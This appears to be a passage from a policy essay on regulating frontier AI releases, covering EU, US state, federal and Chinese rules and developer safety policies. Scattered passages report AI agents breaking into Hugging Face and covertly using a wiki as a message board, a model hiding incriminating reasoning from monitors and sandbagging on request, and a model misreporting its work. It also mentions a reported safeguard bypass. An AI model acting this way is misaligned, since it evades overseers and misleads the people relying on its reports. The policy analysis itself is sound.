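The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said at the time that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale", according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

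The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq dates them to August 29, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. The earlier date is more credible because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers of these models, and August 29 was a Saturday. The Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing on September 1, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

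Reports also differ on who received which questions. Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and a second set, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data. Arab 48 reports that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, sent replies about safety and security. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which may explain part of the difference. Well under 30 companies may therefore have had to answer detailed safety questions.

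The letters were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems that the Office supervises, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request. Developers of general-purpose models must answer even if the request is called "simple", because Article 91 obliges them to supply the information and Article 101 allows a fine if they don't.

On September 11 a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with particular incidents. Regnier's "extreme cases" is a stricter condition than the Act's "necessary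 and appropriate", so the Commission may intend to use the power less often than the law allows.

The Commission didn't say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. According to Cornelißen, most requests went to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and the Commission said it was in close contact with both developers. Informal talks may get answers faster than a formal request, but they leave outsiders with less to check, and fines for misleading answers apply to formal requests.

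One incident has already raised the question of whether companies report on time. On September 5 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the incident, but Regnier would not say when. Cornelißen cites a press report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. Under the code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. If the Commission classes the use of the wiki as such a breach, the date of the report will show whether OpenAI met this deadline.

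European officials have also begun to examine models that their developers consider dangerous. OpenAI announced on September 1 that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its policy for cyber capabilities. By September 10, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5. A developer's warning is a strong reason for the Commission to evaluate a model, but not enough for a recall, because the rating describes what the model can do before safeguards are applied. The Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU. It is building secure test environments so that it can examine models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

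In October Virkkunen said that the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. Arab 48 reported on October 11 that the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not named the companies. Mätzler wrote in December that the AI Office had also set up a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on these models, and had appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. These steps help the Commission gather evidence but do not take any model off the market.

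### Who decides what "systemic risk" means

Carey argues that the AI Act turns uncertainty about AI into a legal category without resolving it. In finance, systemic risk means that one institution's failure can bring down others, as happened in 2008. The Act extends the term to the mostly speculative harm that a model might do to society. It also uses graded risk categories for AI systems but classifies models only as having systemic risk or not.

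Carey still wants regulation, but sees two practical problems with this concept. One is that companies end up deciding what systemic risk consists of. The code partly addresses this by naming four risks that every company must assess and by requiring measurable tiers. But it leaves open the most important question, how much danger is too much. Two companies could set their biology tiers at very different levels and both claim to comply. The chapter repeatedly calls for "appropriate" measures, which its glossary defines as those suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, but this definition gives companies little guidance on how strict to be.

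The other problem is that the Act separates models from the systems that other companies build with them. Suppose a start-up connects Larch to laboratory equipment in a way that nobody foresaw. Larch's developer would not have assessed that use, and the start-up's product might not be on the Act's list of high-risk systems. Even if it were, the rules for those systems do not apply until December 2027. The code requires the developer to consider foreseeable uses and to update its report when the uses change materially. This narrows the gap but can't close it, because the developer may not know what its customers have built.

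The chairs' published statement doesn't directly defend letting companies set their own tiers, but the chapter suggests a reason. One recital calls finding the best safety methods "an evolving challenge" and says that companies deserve recognition for alternatives that work at least as well. Tiers written into the code could soon be out of date, because the chairs proposed a review about every two years and developers release new models far more often.

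Setting the tiers in advance also makes a bad result harder to excuse, as Koessler and colleagues argued about risk thresholds. The AI Office receives each unredacted framework within five business days of its completion. Officials can therefore compare companies' tiers and ask the company with the most lenient ones to justify them, though with 36 evaluators they can't examine every explanation closely.

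This argument is weaker if a company can move a tier once a model approaches it. The code lets companies revise their frameworks but requires them to record what changed and why. The framework must remain state of the art, but the code does not require a new tier to be as strict as the old one. The AI Office should therefore compare the tier that justified a release with the one in force when testing began.

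## American and Chinese rules on releasing AI models

Legislators in California and New York tried to let their states stop the release of dangerous models, as the European Commission can. They sought to ban the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk", but neither ban is in force.

| Law | Who judges the risk | Standard | Can the state stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | The developer, then a court if the state sues | No "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Yes, by court order |
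| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | The developer | The developer's own published framework | The act gives no such power |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | The developer, then a court if the state sues | No "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Yes, by court order |
| New York's RAISE Act, final version (from January 2027) | The developer | The developer's own published framework | Only for missing paperwork |

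### The ban that California's governor vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. It barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological or similar weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

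The bill didn't define "unreasonable risk", a phrase that also appears in the federal statute on toxic chemicals. It listed four things a court should consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. California's attorney general could have used the last against Larch's developer, which spent only four days on biology.

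Under the bill, the attorney general could have asked a court to block a release, but might have learned of the problem too late. The bill required the developer to assess the model before release and keep detailed records of its tests, but allowed up to 30 days after release to send the state a statement of compliance. An early warning would probably have had to come from an employee, whom the bill protected from retaliation.

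Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argued that opponents had misrepresented how confident developers had to be that their models were safe. The bill did not require developers to prove that a model was harmless, and legislators had softened its wording that summer, replacing a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take "reasonable care".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on empirical evidence about AI systems. His first objection is an argument for a wider law. The second makes sense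 for a hiring tool but not for Larch, whose information about viruses would be dangerous wherever a terrorist could use it.

### What SB 53 requires instead

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has no ban on unreasonable risk. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), "implement" and "comply with" it. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a violation.

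SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

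This definition specifies which dangers developers should write about, but not how much danger is acceptable. Britain's limit for industrial accidents also applies to those that kill 50 or more people, but it sets a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. SB 53 sets no maximum frequency, so each developer chooses its own.

Larch's developer could therefore legally release the model on schedule if it published an honest summary of its four-day test, unless its own framework required more testing. Holding developers to their own frameworks makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend promising less. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the original RAISE bill because it required companies to have reasonable safeguards and not to release models that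 posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

SB 53's supporters could reply that disclosure will show regulators what a reasonable standard looks like. That is a fair reason to start with disclosure, much as Schuett and colleagues recommended starting with broad principles. But legislators also limited what the state will learn by narrowing certain categories of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Regulators would learn a lot about how likely a disaster is from near misses.

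### How New York's ban disappeared

New York's bill began much like SB 1047. An early version published by the New York State Senate barred large developers from releasing any frontier model if doing so would pose "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could seek a court order, or a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. National Law Review reported that the ban was still in the bill when the legislature passed it in June 2025.

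Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it the following year. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) called her proposed changes "a complete rewrite" and said that legislators strengthened them somewhat. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* noted that the act she signed still barred developers from deploying a model without safeguards against unreasonable risk.

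The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the article and replaced it with one similar to SB 53. The new article does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the article no longer mentions court orders to stop a violation.

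Read literally, New York's RAISE Act may have banned unreasonably risky models for eight days in March 2026. The governor signed the original act on December 19, 2025, and it was due to take effect 90 days later, on March 19. She did not sign the amendment, which moved the starting date to January 1, 2027, until March 27, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

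The one remaining restriction on release in New York is that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, which covers its name, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The requirement is the same regardless of how dangerous the model is, so a developer that has filed correctly can release even a very dangerous one.

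Larch's developer would again be bound by its own framework. It could change the framework, release Larch and publish its reasons within 30 days after the change. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. If the developer claimed that four days of testing had ruled out any biological danger, the attorney general would have a decent case against it.

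Michael Borgia, a lawyer quoted by Cybersecurity Law Report, pointed out that the words "foreseeable" and "material" let companies set aside risks that they plausibly consider to be neither. Larch's developer might set aside the biology risk by citing the least worried of the three experts. It could hardly do so if a beginners' trial had shown the risk to be foreseeable and material, so the developer has another reason not to run the trial.

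New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face in July apparently injured nobody, so it probably wouldn't count on that basis. It might still count under another category, which covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the public will not be able to obtain these reports under the state's records law.

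New York may yet become stricter. In November it announced that a state research centre would test models independently (Shanklin, 2026, *New York will independently test AI models*). The governor also raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The existing act lets its new office write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements, which seems a weak basis for requiring a kill switch. A May 2026 bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, would give the office a stronger basis and require minimum standards by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The phrase would return as a guide for officials writing rules, rather than as a ban that a court applies to each release.

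### What auditors can add

SB 1047 and the early RAISE bill would both have required a yearly independent audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms that the final RAISE Act does not require one. Illinois has taken up audits in SB 315, and California's 2026 laws deal with the auditors themselves.

An audit's value depends on the standard the auditor uses. An auditor who checks only whether Larch's developer followed its own framework could approve the four-day test if the framework promised four days, so the company would still have decided how much risk to run. A bill on the New York State Senate's website would go a little further by having outside verifiers also report whether a company's public statements about catastrophic risk conflict with their findings. That would make it harder to describe a weak test as a strong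 one, but it would not by itself keep a model off the market.

Auditors also need to be independent of the companies that pay them. A developer can choose a lenient auditor as easily as it can set a lenient threshold, so rules about who may conduct an audit matter as much as the requirement to have one.

### Negligence and reasonable care

The statutes leave the ordinary law of negligence in place, and RAISE gives victims no new right to sue. Someone injured in an attack would have to show that Larch's developer owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury.

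The developer could not defend a four-day test merely by showing that its rivals' tests are just as short. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. The paper argues that, by the same reasoning, voluntary AI standards already carry some legal weight because a court can treat them as evidence of reasonable practice.

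Learned Hand, who decided the tugboat case, put the comparison into a formula in 1947. A person is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. In practice, the relevant figure is how much the precaution would reduce that probability.

Suppose that releasing Larch without the beginners' trial creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If the trial would halve the risk for the one year that Larch is on sale, it is worth $5 million. Skipping the trial would therefore be negligent if it cost $2 million, but not if it cost $20 million.

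In the second case the risk is still 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the limit of 1 in 100,000 that a regulator might borrow from British industrial safety. Reasonable care depends on what the developer did, while acceptable risk depends on how much danger remains. A developer can therefore take reasonable care and still release a model that is too dangerous, because every further precaution costs too much. Leaving out a cheap precaution can be negligent even when the model's risk is well below the limit.

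The formula is also more lenient than the British duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If "gross disproportion" means a cost of more than three times the benefit, that duty would require any trial costing up to $15 million. The company would also have to prove that the cost was excessive, whereas in a negligence case the victim usually has the burden of proof.

A court could find that releasing Larch was itself unreasonable, but judges more often look for a particular precaution that the defendant should have taken. The victim would also have to prove that the missing trial would have prevented the attack, which is difficult when nobody knows what it would have found. The developer would blame the attacker, although a criminal's act doesn't always excuse a defendant who should have foreseen it. The case would come only after people had died, and the damages might exceed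 everything the company owns. Kierans and colleagues describe the same gap in nuclear power, where American law caps an operator's liability even though the harm could exceed the cap. Negligence law can make developers more careful before a release, but it is a poor substitute for deciding whether the release should happen.

### Federal tests without a federal veto

The US federal government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Developers take part voluntarily, and a poor result does not legally prevent them from releasing a model.

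On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department nevertheless sent Anthropic a private letter requiring US permission before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone worldwide. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

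The evidence was a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies Amazon as the source and says the method supposedly gave Fable the abilities of Mythos, which is unusually good at exploiting security flaws. Anthropic said that the letter did not explain the concern in detail and that officials had described one limited method only verbally. The method was to ask the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, according to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026). Anthropic said that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

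Before the release, Anthropic had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI safety body and others. It said nobody had found a complete bypass. It argued that if officials applied the same standard to every company, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic is right if the standard is that no one can ever get around a safeguard, since that would require zero risk. But the government may have been worried more narrowly that this method unlocked an especially dangerous ability. Outsiders can't tell, because nearly everything public about the evidence comes from Anthropic. A court following *Pfizer* would have wanted the department's reasons in writing, including why the comparable models stayed on sale. The order also matched the danger badly, because an American criminal can misuse a bypass as easily as a foreign criminal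 can.

Officials did review the controls quickly, which is one virtue of a provisional measure. On June 26 the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future models. The department reserved the right to reconsider its decision.

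Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Drug regulators use similar language, but no statute had set a test for approving an AI model. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, and OpenAI complied. For a few weeks, the United States had something close to a licensing system, but the government had published no standard of risk, and there were doubts about whether export law allowed the system.

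Later federal action has been mostly voluntary. On September 29 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is not legally enforceable, so nobody can use it to stop a release, although Trump called it "morally binding". A victim's lawyer might still cite it as evidence of what reasonable developers do. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026).

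Congress could replace the state laws with a national one. *The Frontier Act*, a U.S. House bill published on Representative Lori Trahan's website, uses definitions close to those of SB 53, but it would count loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. Officials would therefore receive reports of near misses that the California and New York laws leave out. Trump has opposed separate state rules, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

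### China's pass rates

Chinese measures in force since August 2023 require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company carries out the assessment or hires somebody to do it, and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reviews the result. Officials can keep a service off the market by refusing to accept the filing. The measures do not cover a model that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public in China.

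The Chinese national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025, gives the numerical criteria for the assessment. It is formally only recommended, but it gives companies a benchmark.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 98% acceptable for machine checks of a tenth of the data, 96% for human checks |
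| The model's answers | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

A fixed pass rate is much clearer than "unreasonable risk". A company knows the target before the test, and an official can repeat the test and get a similar result. If a model's true rate of acceptable answers were 88 percent, it would have only about a 3 percent chance of reaching 90 percent on 1,000 random questions. The last two rows limit both failures to refuse and needless refusals, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

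The standard's numerical thresholds work less well for rare, severe dangers. It lists 31 risks, which mostly concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations and the rights of individuals. The question bank needs only 20 questions on some of them. A model could fail all 20 and still score 99 percent on a bank of 2,000, because the pass rate covers all the answers together. A 10 percent failure rate may be tolerable for clumsy or offensive answers, but not for instructions on making a virus more contagious.

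The tests also measure how a model answers a fixed set of questions, not what a determined person could get it to do. Larch could pass by refusing 285 of the 300 forbidden questions, even if its answers to the other 15 were the ones a terrorist needed. It could also refuse all 300 and then help somebody who worded the request differently. The standard includes nothing like the beginners' trial, and its question bank would not show what thousands of copies of a model do together.

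The 2024 forerunner of China's standard advised companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no pass rate for any of these. A percentage would be the wrong kind of threshold for such dangers anyway. A regulator could keep the fixed rates for common faults and add a separate test in which skilled attackers try to get dangerous help from the model. The model would fail if they succeeded even once and could repeat the result.

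## How developers act when they cannot rule a danger out

Outside China, a developer can usually release a frontier model without asking permission, so the decision depends mostly on the developer's own safety policy. The American export order against Anthropic in June 2026 was a rare exception. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have treated several of their most capable models as though they had a dangerous ability because tests couldn't rule it out.

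### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model, although it had not established that the model needed them. Its policy at the time sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that a model also needed ASL-3 protections if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

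The evidence that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous was indirect. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company's previous best, on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. But Anthropic could not yet tell whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold that requires these protections, and it noted that this takes longer to determine the closer a model gets.

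Anthropic's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read questions and answers as they appear and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. They needed some extra computing power and occasionally blocked harmless questions. The company also paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers and let vetted customers apply for exemptions. It used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft, including a limit on how fast data can leave its computers, which would slow the theft of a file as large as the weights.

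Anthropic said it might lift the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. This resembles a provisional measure in trade law, except that no outside body could make Anthropic finish the review within a reasonable time.

In the same launch, Anthropic judged that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, did not approach the ASL-3 threshold, and that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections. So the company ruled some dangers out, and used the cautious rule where a model was too close to the threshold for the tests to show which side it was on.

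### OpenAI's "High" ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework policy rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In July 2025, the company launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met this definition but would treat it as High anyway.

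OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and had experts review other requests that its systems flagged. Fortune (2025) reported that an OpenAI employee said releasing the model without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also ran outside tests on the model, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

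A company could honestly write that it has "no definitive evidence" of a danger whether it thought the danger 5 percent or 80 percent likely, so a regulator would also want to know the company's estimate.

OpenAI repeated the formula for GPT-5, and by February 2026 it was routinely treating its recent models as High in biology. This makes sense if each model is more capable than the last. But a precaution applied to every new model is no longer provisional, and a label they all share doesn't help anyone tell which models are more dangerous.

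That February, OpenAI extended the rule to cyberattacks with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it can build working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* described the previous version as very capable but short of High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex system card* said the company could no longer rule out that the new model had reached that level. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less careful and posted that the model "hits" High.

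OpenAI reserved some advanced uses for trusted customers. Its *Cyber Safety* describes another measure, in which automatic monitors send high-risk requests to an older, less capable model. A false alarm therefore harms innocent customers less, because they get a weaker answer instead of none.

None of these measures would protect a model whose weights anyone can download. In July 2025 OpenAI indefinitely delayed the release of such a model to run more safety tests. Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Because OpenAI could not add a reliable filter after release, it had to rule the danger out first. Its researchers trained a version of the model for biological and cyber misuse and concluded that even this version fell short of the High threshold.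 OpenAI then published the model in August.

### GPT-6 Astra

The best-documented case began on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for an unreleased model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) counts a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

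OpenAI based its doubt on preliminary tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's tool use for risky actions.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned training run. The slowdown was partly a response to harm that had already happened, the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it monitored.

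By September 1, OpenAI had replaced "cannot rule out" with a finding that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

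Astra's release on September 3 depended on another judgement, that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59 percent for Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with ten tries would get past Astra's refusals at least once about 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Preventing harm therefore also depends heavily on OpenAI's classifiers and monitoring, which may stop attacks that get past the refusals.

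OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to people who defend computer systems. Everyone else got a version with stricter limits. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

OpenAI was fairly open about the remaining weaknesses. Its monitors read Astra's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose without being caught, it could. Six days after the release, the company added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

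### Models that companies held back

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's August slowdown might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Anthropic arguably did something similar in April 2026, when it judged Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, too powerful for wide release and offered it only to selected organisations.

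The *Economist* article *Mythical monster* (2026) compares Mythos with GPT-2, which OpenAI initially called too dangerous to release in 2019 but released later that year. No disaster followed, even from far more powerful successors. In hindsight the warning looks like a false alarm, but it did little harm because it delayed a model with few practical uses by only months. The GPT-2 case is weak evidence about Mythos, because Anthropic had already observed that Mythos was skilled at hacking.

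In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at finishing demanding work without help, but worse at being honest with users about what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It also sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

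Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from lazily giving up when it meets an obstacle. OpenAI has not published the passing score, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

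OpenAI cancelled the release because its tests had found the faults, not because it had failed to rule a danger out. It also gave up relatively little by cancelling, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and customers have their own reasons to avoid a model that misreports its work. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. But cancelling a release does not address risks inside the company, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test.

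Anthropic's next decision was closer to the pure cautious rule. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as explaining that the classifiers against misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one model during further testing. The company paused because its safeguards were not ready, and it did not require proof that anyone would misuse the new models.

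### Why the rule mostly adds safeguards

Under an ordinary threshold rule, a developer adds safeguards only after tests show that a model is dangerous, so a model with inconclusive results goes on sale without them. Under the cautious rule, the developer also adds safeguards when the results are inconclusive, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to leave them out. Larch's four-day biology test did not rule out the danger, so Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required a biology filter and better protection for Larch's weights.

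The companies' policies require safeguards for a model with a dangerous ability but don't ban its release, so a developer that can't rule out the ability may still release the model once it considers the safeguards good enough. The burden of proof is still formally on the developer, because it has to conclude that the remaining risk is low enough, but the developer also judges whether it has met that burden.

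A developer also loses much less by adding safeguards than by withholding a model, so under the threshold formula it needs less evidence of danger to justify them. It can also prepare safeguards in advance. Anthropic said it adopted the ASL-3 protections early partly to test and improve them before it needed them, and in late 2025 OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High capability in cybersecurity.

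The rule has to be stricter at the next threshold up, where the required safeguards may not exist yet. A company that could not rule out an ability there might have to stop. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4 when it could not yet tell whether Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold. That can be reasonable if the model was far from the higher threshold. But a company has a strong incentive to accept weaker evidence when ruling out an ability lets it release a model than when doing so only spares it from adding a filter.

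A May 2025 post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, objected that Anthropic had not publicly defined ASL-4 when it made this judgement. In 2023 the company had promised to define each level by the time it reached the one below. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. Anthropic had therefore not broken its current policy, but outsiders still had no published definition to check the judgement against.

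### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The companies adopted their biology safeguards without knowing whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble the steps of building a virus.

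Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This result does not by itself show that Anthropic and OpenAI had raised a false alarm.

The trial was too small to rule out a large effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. At the upper end, AI would double a beginner's chance of success from 6.6 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that large, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many in total as this one had.

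The result is about 2.6 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the success rate, when each hypothesis is given the baseline success rate that best fits the data. A regulator who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling from 50 percent to about 28 percent. That is a real change, but it is too small to justify removing a safeguard against mass casualties.

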